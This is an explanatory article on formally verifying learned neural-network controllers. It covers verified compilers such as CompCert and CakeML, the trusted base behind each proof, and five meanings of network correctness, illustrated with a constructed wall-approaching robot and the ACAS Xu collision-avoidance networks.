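# Formal verification of learned controllers: what proofs of correct translation can certify

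## What are a learned controller, a specification and a verified compiler?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or device behaves as a precise written statement requires. Tools for it have existed for more than forty years, as Ringer, Sergey and colleagues recount in *QED at Large* (2020), and for most of that time people used them on programs written by hand. A learned controller, by contrast, is a neural network that controls a physical system, and a training procedure rather than a programmer sets the numbers inside it. Proofs about such a controller draw on both control engineering and programming language theory, which use different vocabularies, so the basic terms need careful definition.

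### The controller and its loop

A controller is the component that reads the state of a system and chooses the next action. The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment: a position, say, and a speed. The plant is the physical system under control, as a mathematical model describes it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the state at step t as xₜ, the controller as a function π and the plant as a function f. The controller picks the action π(xₜ), and the plant turns the state and the action into the next state:

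xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

This equation describes the closed loop, which is the controller and plant together. Each action changes the state that the controller reads next, so a slightly wrong action can lead to a state where the next action is worse.

Learned controllers have already flown a racing drone and a satellite. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose network takes an estimate of the drone's position and motion and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three human world-champion pilots in knockout heats. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 30 October 2025 a network turned InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, to a commanded orientation in orbit. The network acted once a second on the satellite's reaction wheels, which are spinning masses whose acceleration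 rotates the satellite the other way. The satellite took 114 seconds to settle within one degree of the target.

### What a network computes

The networks in this field are mostly feed-forward networks, which means that numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice for that function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

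ReLU(z) = z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Without a function like this between the layers, their weighted sums would combine into a single weighted sum, and the network could only represent straight lines and planes. With ReLU, it can represent any shape made of flat pieces joined at creases. Several of the drone's networks use ReLU, but the fastest one uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, and the satellite's network uses another smooth function called SiLU. The choice affects which proof methods can be used, since some only work on flat pieces.

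Both machines use networks that are small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 64 units each, but the connections between those layers alone have 8,192 weights.

Training sets the network's weights automatically. An algorithm starts from more or less arbitrary values, then repeatedly scores what the network does and shifts the weights a little in the direction that improves the score. The score may measure agreement with recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, which produced both the drone's network and the satellite's, the score is a reward for the network's actions in a simulator. Djebko and colleagues gave a large reward for holding the satellite within about one degree of its target, a moderate one for getting closer, and penalties for drifting away or spinning. They trained for 500 million simulated time steps, or about sixteen years of flight at one action a second.

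*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of neural networks as programs that emerge from data, with no direct human guidance on how to do the computation. A learned controller's table of weights lacks the traces of intent that a hand-written controller usually contains, such as a variable called `minimum_distance` or a branch for emergencies.

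### A robot and a wall

A small robot, constructed for illustration and not modelled on any real product, makes all of this concrete. It stands p metres from a wall and drives towards it. Once a second its controller sets the approach speed v, in metres per second, by the rule

v = w·ReLU(p) − w·ReLU(p − 10) − b

This is a feed-forward network with one input, one hidden layer of two ReLU units and one output. The numbers w and b stand for values that training would choose. In this simple plant model, the robot moves at speed v for one second, so its next distance from the wall is p − v. The requirement is that p ≥ 0 at all times, meaning the robot never drives into the wall.

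Suppose that training settles on w = 0.9 and b = 0. Three distances show how the rule behaves.

| Distance p | ReLU(p) | ReLU(p − 10) | Speed v | Next distance p − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 45 − 36 = 9 | 41 |

Within 10 metres of the wall, the robot covers nine tenths of the remaining distance every second. Beyond 10 metres, the second ReLU unit switches on and cancels any further increase in speed, so the speed stays at 9 metres per second. A robot that starts at 50 metres passes through 41, 32, 23, 14, 5, 0.5 and 0.05 metres, and keeps approaching the wall without touching it.

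### Specification and semantics

A specification states precisely which behaviours are allowed. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, treats it as a predicate, a test that every possible behaviour of a program either passes or fails. For the robot, the specification is the inequality p ≥ 0.

That inequality leaves out much of what people want from the robot. With w = 0 and b = 0, the robot meets the specification but never moves. Researchers who verify controllers therefore often add a second requirement. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system as safe only if, from every allowed starting state, it avoids the unsafe states at every step and reaches a goal within a fixed time. Even then, a proof that a controller meets its specification cannot show that the specification captures what people want.

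The reward is not a specification either. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines a neural-network-controlled system with the reward function and the set of unsafe states as separate components. Training raises the average reward, but a controller with a high average can still crash occasionally. Bahnam and colleagues simulated 100 runs for each of the drone's networks, varying the physical parameters by up to 30 per cent. Roughly nine runs in ten succeeded, which is impressive for a racing drone but would be poor for a lift.

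A proof also needs semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of what a program, a network or a file computes. The table above relies on an unstated definition in which 0.9 is exactly nine tenths and every operation is exact. Binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.9 exactly, so the same formula has a slightly different meaning on a computer that uses them. Sometimes nobody has written the definition down. For example, engineers commonly exchange trained networks in a file format called ONNX, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no formula for the result.

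### Testing and proof

Each of the three rows in the table is a test that runs the controller on a chosen input and checks the outcome. All three tests pass.

If training instead ends at w = 0.9 and b = −0.05, the robot moves five centimetres per second faster everywhere. The same tests still pass, with next distances of 0.05, 0.95 and 40.95. But at p = 0.2 the speed is 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 and the next distance is −0.03, which means the robot has hit the wall. It also hits the wall when it starts from 1 metre, reaching 0.05 after one second and −0.045 after two. More tests would probably have caught this fault, since the robot has only one input. But the satellite's network has 39 inputs, and no list of tests covers more than a tiny fraction of their combinations.

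A proof covers all inputs at once. With the original setting, w = 0.9 and b = 0, there are two cases. If p is between 0 and 10, the second ReLU unit gives zero and the next distance is p − 0.9p = 0.1p, which is not negative. If p is greater than 10, the speed is 9 and the next distance is p − 9, which is greater than 1. These cases cover every non-negative distance, so the robot cannot go through the wall in a single step from any of them. With b = −0.05, the same argument fails in the first case and shows exactly which distances are unsafe. The next distance is 0.1p − 0.05, which is negative when p is less than half a metre.

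With two ReLU units, the cases can be checked by hand. A network with three layers of 64 units has 192, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 2¹⁹² combinations, a 58-digit number. Many of these can never occur, but too many remain to check by hand. Network verifiers are programs that automate this work by searching for a proof of the property or an input that breaks it.

Researchers use an interactive theorem prover for arguments that need human ideas. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. The main examples are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, Lean, HOL4 and Agda. Ringer and colleagues restrict their survey to provers in which a small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. The tools that help to find a proof can be large and even faulty, because the kernel rejects any bad result they produce. Kernels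 can be very small, and the survey mentions one proof checker, built for machine code, of fewer than 2,700 lines.

### Compilers and the trusted base

A compiler translates the text a programmer writes, the source program, into machine code that a processor can run. Compilers are complicated and contain mistakes. Ringer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs as tests, exposed 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. The worst bugs cause the compiler to turn a correct program into incorrect machine code without warning. Leroy was concerned about people who go to great trouble to prove a source program correct and then lose the guarantee in translation.

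A verified compiler closes that gap with a machine-checked proof that whenever it produces code, the code behaves as the semantics of the source program prescribes. Yallop's *Verified compilation* (2025) presents two well-known examples, CompCert for C and CakeML for a variant of Standard ML. The proof does not show that the source program does what it should. If the robot's rule has b = −0.05, a verified compiler will produce machine code that drives the robot into the wall, exactly as the source does.

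Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply but is not itself proved. John Rushby introduced the idea in computer security in 1981, and Ringer and colleagues describe an existing way of sorting its contents into three groups. These are formal models, such as a mathematical description of a processor, which may not match the chip; components that have no model at all, such as an operating system; and the software that checks the proofs. In the robot's case, the trusted base includes the equation "next distance = p − v" and the assumption that the distance sensor reads p correctly.

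### From requirement to world

For a robot to meet a written requirement to stop short of a wall, every link must hold in a chain of six parts: the requirement, the network property, the network, the code, the machine and the physical world.

The requirement that p ≥ 0 at all times is about a robot and a wall, not the network, so somebody has to turn it into a network property, a statement about the network's outputs for every input in a given set. The natural candidate here is that v ≤ p for every p ≥ 0. Connecting this property to the requirement takes an argument about the closed loop. Akinwande and colleagues stress that checking a network in isolation is a different task from checking it together with its plant, and so far a much more scalable one. Connecting the two may also take a change of units. In the satellite, software scales values in degrees and revolutions per minute to numbers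 between −1 and 1 before the network receives them, and other software must turn the network's outputs back into torques.

Next, the trained network must have the property. Then the code must compute exactly that network. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that most publications on network verification simply assume the code does so. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a framework for defining and verifying networks inside the Lean theorem prover, lists some of the ways the executed network can differ from the analysed one, including floating-point behaviour, data layout and input preprocessing.

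The machine must execute the code as its manual describes. On InnoCube, that machine is a 40 MHz microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory, in orbit. The physical world comes last, where wheels slip and battery voltage drops. During the drone's fastest lap, Bahnam and colleagues measured forces and motor speeds that differed substantially from their nominal model and at times went beyond the 30 per cent margin. The drone finished the lap, but a proof that assumed the 30 per cent margin would not have covered those moments.

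## What does a proof of correct translation establish?

Compilation is one of the steps between a system's requirements and its behavior in the world, and a single proof about that step can cover every program the compiler accepts. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes CompCert, Leroy's C compiler, as the first realistic compiler with such a proof.

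### The theorem and its corollary

Leroy states the theorem in terms of observable behaviours. A program's behaviour is the record of its exchanges with the outside world, such as reading a sensor or setting a motor, and of whether and how the run ends. It does not include internal calculations. The program may stop normally, run forever, or "go wrong" by attempting something the language leaves undefined, such as dividing an integer by zero. Suppose a programmer writes the robot's rule, with w = 0.9 and b = 0, as a C program that reads the distance and sets the speed once a second. If the robot starts 50 metres from the wall, the program's behaviour begins "read 50, set 9, read 41, set 9" and never ends.

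Let S be the source program and T its translation, and write S ⇓ B for "S can run with behaviour B". The preservation theorem is:

If the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program T without reporting an error, and S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S.

So the translated program never does anything that its source could not have done. The theorem allows the compiler to report an error because some programs exceed its capacity. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether a compiler accepts useful programs. The theorem excludes programs that go wrong so that the compiler can optimise more freely. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a good compiler deletes the division, and the translation then runs normally where the source would not. The implication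 goes only from T to S because C sometimes permits several behaviours. For example, C allows more than one order for evaluating the parts of an expression, and the compiler chooses one.

What users of a compiler care about is whether the translation meets their specification. For the robot's program, a suitable specification is that whenever the program reads a distance p ≥ 0, the next speed it sets is at most p. Call this Spec, and let it also forbid going wrong. Suppose somebody has proved that every behaviour of S satisfies Spec. Then S cannot go wrong, so the theorem applies. Take any behaviour B of T. By the theorem, B is also a behaviour of S, so B satisfies Spec. Since B could have been any behaviour of T, all of them satisfy Spec:

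S ⊨ Spec implies T ⊨ Spec

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Nothing in this argument depends on what Spec demands, so one proof about the compiler serves every specification. Leroy considers the alternative of proving only that the compiler preserves one particular specification. If that specification were "print a prime number", the compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11. This would permit more optimisations, but a change to the specification could mean doing the proof again.

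The corollary covers only specifications about what the program reads and sets. The robot's requirement, p ≥ 0 at all times, also depends on how the robot moves, which the C program does not describe. The corollary does not cover time or memory either. Leroy's proof assumes unlimited memory, and his compiler can increase a program's use of the stack, the memory that holds the working data of functions while they run. A program that needs N bytes of stack according to its source may therefore run out of space after translation. He suggests finding a memory bound for the translated code, which is feasible for most critical embedded software because it generally avoids recursion and function pointers. He notes that compilation does not naturally preserve execution time either, so an engineer who needs an answer every second, or 500 times a second, has to establish that separately.

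### Forward and backward simulation

The preservation theorem is a backward simulation, which means that it matches what the translation does to the same behaviour in the source. Most of Leroy's proof works in the other direction. He proves a forward simulation, in which every behaviour of S, apart from going wrong, is also a behaviour of T. This is easier because he can follow the source program one step at a time and show what the translation does in response. But it is a weaker result, because T might have other behaviours. If the robot's translated program sometimes set a speed of 9, as the source does, and sometimes set 90, the forward simulation would still hold.

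Forward simulation implies backward simulation when the source program S cannot go wrong and the translated program T is deterministic, meaning that T has only one possible behaviour in a given environment. S has some behaviour B, and by forward simulation T has B too. Since B is T's only behaviour, every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S, which is what backward simulation requires.

Leroy proves determinism separately. He finds this easy because his target is assembly language for a single thread, where the current state and the next instruction determine the next state. The environment must also be deterministic, so he models it as a function that determines the answer to each request from the program. A noisy distance sensor fits this model because the argument can be applied separately to each possible sequence of readings.

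To prove the forward simulation, Leroy defines when a state of S matches a state of T. A typical condition is that the source variable p holds the same number as a particular processor register. He then shows that the initial states match, and that whenever S takes a step from a matching state, T can take steps that produce the same external events and lead to a matching state. By induction, the states keep matching for the whole run. One source step often becomes several machine steps. For example, the single line that calculates the robot's speed becomes multiplications and subtractions.

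The compiler removes other source steps. If S took infinitely many steps that had no counterpart in T, T could be stuck while the states still matched. Leroy rules this out by attaching a measure to the source state that must fall at every removed step and cannot fall forever. He needs this to cover programs that run forever, as controllers normally do.

### Proving the compiler

Simulations can be chained. If two successive stages of a compiler each preserve behaviour, the two combined do too. Leroy could therefore prove each stage separately. The CompCert website now lists 16 proved stages, which pass through 10 intermediate languages and end in assembly code for PowerPC, ARM, RISC-V or x86 processors.

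The 2009 version of CompCert, which compiled a simplified relative of C to PowerPC code only, took about two person-years and 37,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler itself accounted for 14 per cent of those lines, and the specifications and proofs were about six times as long. The loss of speed is modest. According to the CompCert website, the compiled code is about 10 per cent slower than code from GCC 4 at its first level of optimisation and 20 per cent slower than at its third. The website also reports lower performance on programs with a lot of matrix computation, a drawback for neural networks because most of their computation is of this kind.

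Some control engineers start from Lustre instead of C. A Lustre program is a set of equations between streams, and a stream is the sequence of values a variable takes, one per cycle. The robot's rule would be a single equation between the stream of distances and the stream of speeds. Bourke, Brun and colleagues introduced Vélus, a verified compiler for Lustre, in 2017. *The CoCompiler* (2025), which presents a tool for translating C back into Lustre, summarises how Vélus works. Vélus first rewrites the equations in a simpler standard form, then replaces streams with stored state, and eventually produces Clight, one of CompCert's C-like languages. A Rocq proof covers this translation, and CompCert's own proof covers the translation from Clight to assembly code. An engineer can therefore prove a property of the equations and conclude that it holds for the assembly code, without reasoning about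 C.

### Checking each translation

Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks each of its outputs instead. A validator is a program that compares S with T and accepts the pair only if it can establish that T preserves the behaviour of S. No program can decide this in every case, so a validator has to reject some correct translations. Leroy shows that if the validator is proved correct, an unproved compiler followed by this check is as good as a verified compiler, because the validator rejects all incorrect code.

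CompCert uses this method internally. An unproved heuristic assigns variables to processor registers, and a checker that has been proved correct examines the result. In Leroy's experience, the method works best for advanced optimisations, where checking a result is often much simpler than producing it.

Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe an industrial use of the idea in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*. Their employer, Framatome, makes control systems that shut down nuclear reactors safely. Engineers draw these controllers as diagrams, in which lines carry signals between blocks such as adders and switches. One example, a standard PID controller, has 17 blocks and 24 internal signals. A code generator turns the diagram into C, and an independent verifier checks that the diagram and the code contain the same blocks and connections. The verifier also checks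 that every block runs after the blocks that feed it, but it doesn't require an exact order because the diagram leaves the order of unrelated blocks open. CompCert compiles the C code only if these checks succeed.

Berard and Kreckel argue that these comparisons are enough to show that the code preserves the diagram's meaning. To guard against a fault in the verifier, they require it to share no source code with the generator, so that a single mistake does not affect both. This makes an undetected error less likely but does not rule it out, as a proof of the verifier would.

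A validator also needs a reliable account of what the code means. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks the C code that Copilot generates for run-time monitors, programs that watch a system while it operates. CopilotVerifier uses Clang, a compiler that has not been proved correct, to convert the C code into a form that CopilotVerifier can analyse, so a bug in Clang could make it accept bad code. CopilotVerifier's developers accept this risk because Clang is well tested and Copilot uses only a small, well-understood part of C. Copilot's developers had earlier experimented with CompCert, but it did not then support many of their users' processors.

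### Generating code from logic

Proof-producing synthesis starts from a mathematical function instead of a program. A user defines the function in an interactive theorem prover and proves theorems about it. A tool then generates code and a proof that the code computes the function.

Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, explains that the project began around 2012 as a reaction to a common practice. People would prove a function correct in a theorem prover and then have the prover export it to a language such as OCaml or Haskell, with no theorem about the exported code. Most of CompCert is built this way, as Rocq functions that Rocq exports to OCaml.

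CakeML's tool for the HOL4 prover generates a new theorem each time it runs. HOL4 checks that theorem, so a fault in the tool leads to a failed proof rather than incorrect code with a false guarantee. Hupel and Nipkow's generator for Isabelle/HOL also produces CakeML programs. According to Myreen, most of their tool has a proof that covers all its outputs, so the tool does not have to produce most of the proof for each program.

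For the robot, someone could define speed(p) as a function in HOL4, prove that speed(p) ≤ p whenever p ≥ 0, and use the tool to generate the program. The definition would have to use numbers a computer can handle, such as fractions, because no program can calculate with arbitrary real numbers.

The CakeML compiler then translates the program into machine code. It can run inside HOL4, where each compilation produces a theorem that the given source program compiles to a specific list of bytes. Combining this theorem with the proof that the compiler preserves behaviour gives a second theorem about the bytes that does not refer to the compiler. Anyone relying on the second theorem has to trust HOL4 and the model of the processor, but not the compiler. The developers have also compiled the compiler with itself in this way.

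The CakeML website lists six target architectures. The proofs for one of them, a small processor called Silver, extend below the machine code to a description of the processor's circuits. Other researchers have used CakeML to build a verified monitor for physical systems.

The CakeML compiler's theorem also allows the machine code to stop early when memory runs out, because CakeML programs can use lists and integers of any size while real machines have limited memory. A controller that stops this way may leave a machine moving, whereas a text-processing program can be restarted. Myreen reports that the project has since developed a method for proving limits on an individual program's memory use, which can rule out this outcome.

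### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers, including GCC, LLVM and CompCert, with Csmith, a tool they designed to generate programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

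Researchers found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which reads C text and simplifies it before the proved stages begin. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled code returned false. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of C's implicit conversions between number types.

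Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The proof did not rule this out because the description omitted the size limit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary instructions, detected the error.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong-code errors in the stages between the front end and the final assembly code. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the same tests found such errors in those stages of every other compiler they tested. However, their test generator, Csmith, did not produce floating-point calculations, which usually make up nearly all of a neural network. The tests therefore offer less reassurance about a network compiled with CompCert than about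 a program that works with integers.

### What CompCert takes on trust

All eight of those bugs were in CompCert's trusted base. The following list of its main parts draws on the CompCert website, Monniaux and Boulmé's analysis, and an inventory in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021).

| Trusted part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rocq's logic and kernel | Check the proof |
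| Rocq's export to OCaml, and OCaml itself | Turn the proved functions into a compiler that runs |
| Front end | Turns C text into CompCert C, the language where the proof starts |
| Semantics of CompCert C | Defines what source programs mean |
| Semantics of assembly language | Defines what the processor does |
| Assembly expansion | Replaces shorthand instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", with real ones |
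| Assembler and linker | Produce the final executable file |
| Calling conventions | Let the code work with libraries from other compilers |

Some of these parts carry more risk than others. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. They think such a bug is highly unlikely to affect CompCert by accident, because it would have to make Rocq accept a false proof about a fault so rare that testing and inspection had both missed it. They know of no bug in the export to OCaml that could make CompCert produce wrong code, but they note that few large projects use this feature, so it has been tested less than it might seem. The last row of the table matters in practice because CompCert's guarantee covers only programs that it has compiled as a whole, so it does not cover libraries compiled with GCC.

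The trusted base can shrink over time. Framatome's generated code copies many small blocks of data, and CompCert expanded those copies inefficiently, using unproved OCaml code. Berard and Kreckel did not want to add complicated optimisations to unproved code used for a reactor protection system. They moved the expansion into a new stage with its own Rocq proof, in a variant called Chamois-CompCert, and added a checked optimisation that merges neighbouring copies. The change was meant to make the generated code faster, but it also removed the expansion step from the trusted base.

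### A correct translation of an unsafe controller

Now suppose the robot's training ends at w = 1.1 instead of 0.9, with b = 0 as before. At p = 1 the speed is 1.1, so the next distance is −0.1 and the robot hits the wall. The same happens from every positive distance up to 10 metres, because the next distance is p − 1.1p = −0.1p. A robot that starts at 50 metres passes through 39, 28, 17 and 6 metres and then crashes.

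The C programs for the two robots differ in a single constant, and the preservation theorem applies equally to both. Ignoring rounding, when the input is 1, the first program and its machine code both set 0.9, and the second program and its machine code both set 1.1. The compiler has translated both programs correctly. A compiler that changed 1.1 to 0.9 would keep the second robot away from the wall, but its translation would be wrong.

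The corollary applies only when the source program has been proved to have the property in question. With w = 0.9 the speed never exceeds the distance, and the machine code inherits this property. The source does not have the property when w = 1.1, so the corollary gives no guarantee for that program.

The translation must have the same fault as the source. The robot's program has only one possible behaviour for each sequence of sensor readings, and the theorem guarantees that its translation has no others, so the machine code sets an unsafe speed exactly when the source does. A translation can satisfy a specification that its source violates only if the source permits several behaviours, or goes wrong, and the compiler happens to produce acceptable behaviour, which no preservation theorem guarantees.

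Changing the method of translation makes no difference. A validator would accept the machine code for w = 1.1 because it matches the source. HOL4 would generate a program with a valid proof that it computes the w = 1.1 rule. An attempt to prove speed(p) ≤ p would fail, but that proof is about the rule itself and involves no translation. A correct translation can only preserve properties the network already has, so somebody must first decide which property the network should have and prove that it has it.

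## What can it mean for a trained network to be correct?

The source of a trained network is an operator graph and a table of weights. Formats such as ONNX do not fully define the exact arithmetic function that this source denotes. The source also does not state what the network was supposed to compute, and nobody wrote that down elsewhere, whereas a programmer who writes a sorting routine can say what "sorted" means.

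Stewart (2017), in *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, asked when an image-classifying network counts as "correct". He listed three possible answers: when it performs well on a test set, when it performs well in the real world, or when it is proven to generalise to a well-specified distribution of inputs. Researchers who verify controllers have other answers. Five meanings of correctness matter here, and a network can satisfy some but not others.

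### Faithfulness to the trained function

The least demanding meaning takes the trained network itself as the standard. If f is the function that the trained weights define, and code is the program that runs, then the program is correct when

code(x) = f(x) for every input x.

Translation proofs are meant to establish this kind of correctness. The standard is f itself, so any mistake introduced in training counts as correct, as with the robot whose w is 1.1.

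### Low error on the data

Machine learning practitioners usually judge a network f by how often it is right. Let D be the distribution of examples the network will receive in use, and let A(f) be the probability that f gives the right answer on an example drawn from D. The network is correct in this sense if A(f) ≥ a, where a is the required accuracy.

Nobody knows D, so people measure the accuracy Â(f) on a sample of m examples instead. A generalisation bound limits how misleading that measurement can be. If the examples are independent draws from D and played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives

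Pr[A(f) < Â(f) − ε] ≤ e^(−2ε²m).

With 40,000 examples and ε = 0.016, the right-hand side is about one in a billion.

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) presented MLCert, a system for proving such bounds in Rocq. They trained a network with ten hidden ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits. It got 95.7 per cent of 40,000 test images right, so its true accuracy is at least 94 per cent, barring the one-in-a-billion chance of error just mentioned.

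They also derived bounds from the training examples alone, which would help when data are too scarce for a separate test set. Because those examples influenced the weights, the bound has to cover every network that training could have produced. This multiplies the right-hand side by the number of possible weight settings, which is 2 to the power 127,104 for this network, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 53 per cent. Storing each weight in two bits raised the guarantee to 77 per cent, although the network became slightly less accurate.

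MLCert's count works only for a finite number of weight settings. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) removes that restriction with a bound based on how well a family of functions can fit random labels. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) argues that a loose theoretical bound has no practical meaning. It instead certifies the value of a metric that tends to accompany good generalisation, but it does not prove the link between the metric and the true error.

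Even a tight bound has two weaknesses for a controller. It limits only the average error, so it doesn't identify the inputs on which the network fails or limit how bad those failures are. It also holds only while the inputs come from D. Bagnall and Stewart acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if the distribution shifts after deployment or if someone has tampered with the training data. The problem is worse in a closed loop, where each action affects the next input, so the inputs are not independent draws and a retrained controller will visit different states from those in the recorded data.

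### Robustness to small changes

Interest in robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could change a network's classification. For a controller, the equivalent worry is that a tiny sensor error might produce a very different action. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ,

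where ‖·‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small constants. In words, inputs within ε of x̂ give outputs within δ of f(x̂).

When a network chooses from a short list of options, the usual requirement is that its choice stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested this on a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They picked five arbitrary inputs and allowed every input value to vary by up to 0.1. Around three of the inputs, the network's advice never changed. Around the other two, it stayed the same for variations up to 0.025 but changed for some variation of 0.05 or less.

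Robustness at five points does not establish robustness elsewhere in the input space. Nor can a network that gives different advice in different situations keep its advice fixed around every input, because the advice has to change somewhere. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a variant of robustness that permits changes near these boundaries. The more basic weakness is that a robust network can give the same wrong answer to every input in a region. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that robustness is not enough by itself, because some wrong answers matter much more than others, and which ones matter more depends on the application.

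### A rule from the domain: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers worked out what to advise in each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. For an early prototype, researchers trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

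The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height determine which network runs. That network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advice.

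Rules for such a network have the form

P(x) implies Q(f(x)), for every input x,

where P describes a situation and Q describes acceptable outputs. Property 3 is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise clear of conflict. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) gives the exact conditions, in feet, radians and feet per second:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960.

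Katz and colleagues reported that the property holds for all 42 networks to which it applies, after just under eight hours of computing.

The result is much weaker than it sounds, because the property forbids an absurd answer in a situation where no answer would help. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds close at a rate of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, even a strong turn, at three degrees per second, comes far too late.

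A verifier can find a violation, but people have to decide whether the network or the rule is at fault. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the rule was wrong, or at least not what people wanted. Property 8 limits the advice that may follow a weak left turn when the aircraft are far apart in height. It also failed, but here the network's output differed from the original table, and the planned response was to retrain the network.

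Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether aircraft avoid collisions, which is what the rules were supposed to achieve. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They divided the possible situations into a grid and searched backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same height. Within a minute they found situations leading to near-collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one of them the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into danger.

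Random simulation would make the same system look excellent. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 near-collisions. The system therefore avoided near-collisions in more than 99.99 per cent of these simulated encounters, but it still failed in the rest.

### Actions from a proved-safe set

The fifth meaning ties each action to a proof about the plant. Let Safe(s) be a set of actions that somebody has proved safe in state s. The controller π is correct if

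π(s) is in Safe(s), for every state s that the proof covers.

This has the same form as a domain rule, but a separate argument about physical motion connects the rule to the outcome people care about.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives an example with two cars, in which a network controls the rear one. Let p be the gap between them, v their relative speed and B a braking rate. A car that closes at speed v and brakes at rate B needs a distance of v²/2B to match the speed of the car ahead. At 10 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The network therefore has to satisfy

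p > v²/2B implies f(p, v) ≤ −B,

where f(p, v) is the acceleration that it commands, once the formula allows for the scaling of its inputs and outputs. A proof about the cars' motion then shows that the gap never closes.

Finding such a set takes work, and the proof applies to the real plant only to the extent that the model of it is accurate. The set can also be too small. Read literally, this rule makes the rear car brake even when the front car is a kilometre ahead. Larger sets, known as control envelopes, allow acceleration when there is room.

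### Two robots, five tests

We can compare the five meanings using the safe robot, with w = 0.9, and the unsafe one, with w = 1.1. The unsafe robot drives too fast at every distance between 0 and 11 metres, but not beyond, because its speed levels off at 11 metres per second. For the accuracy test, suppose an answer is right if the speed is no greater than the distance, and that 1 per cent of the readings in D lie between 0 and 11 metres.

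| Meaning | Test | w = 0.9 | w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The code sets the speed that the formula gives | Pass | Pass |
| Low error | At least 97% of answers are right | Pass (100%) | Pass (99%) |
| Robustness | Moving the robot 0.1 m changes its speed by at most 0.15 m/s | Pass (0.09) | Pass (0.11) |
| Domain rule | Within 5 m of the wall, speed stays below 6 m/s | Pass (4.5) | Pass (5.5) |
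| Safe set | v ≤ p for every p ≥ 0 | Pass | Fail |

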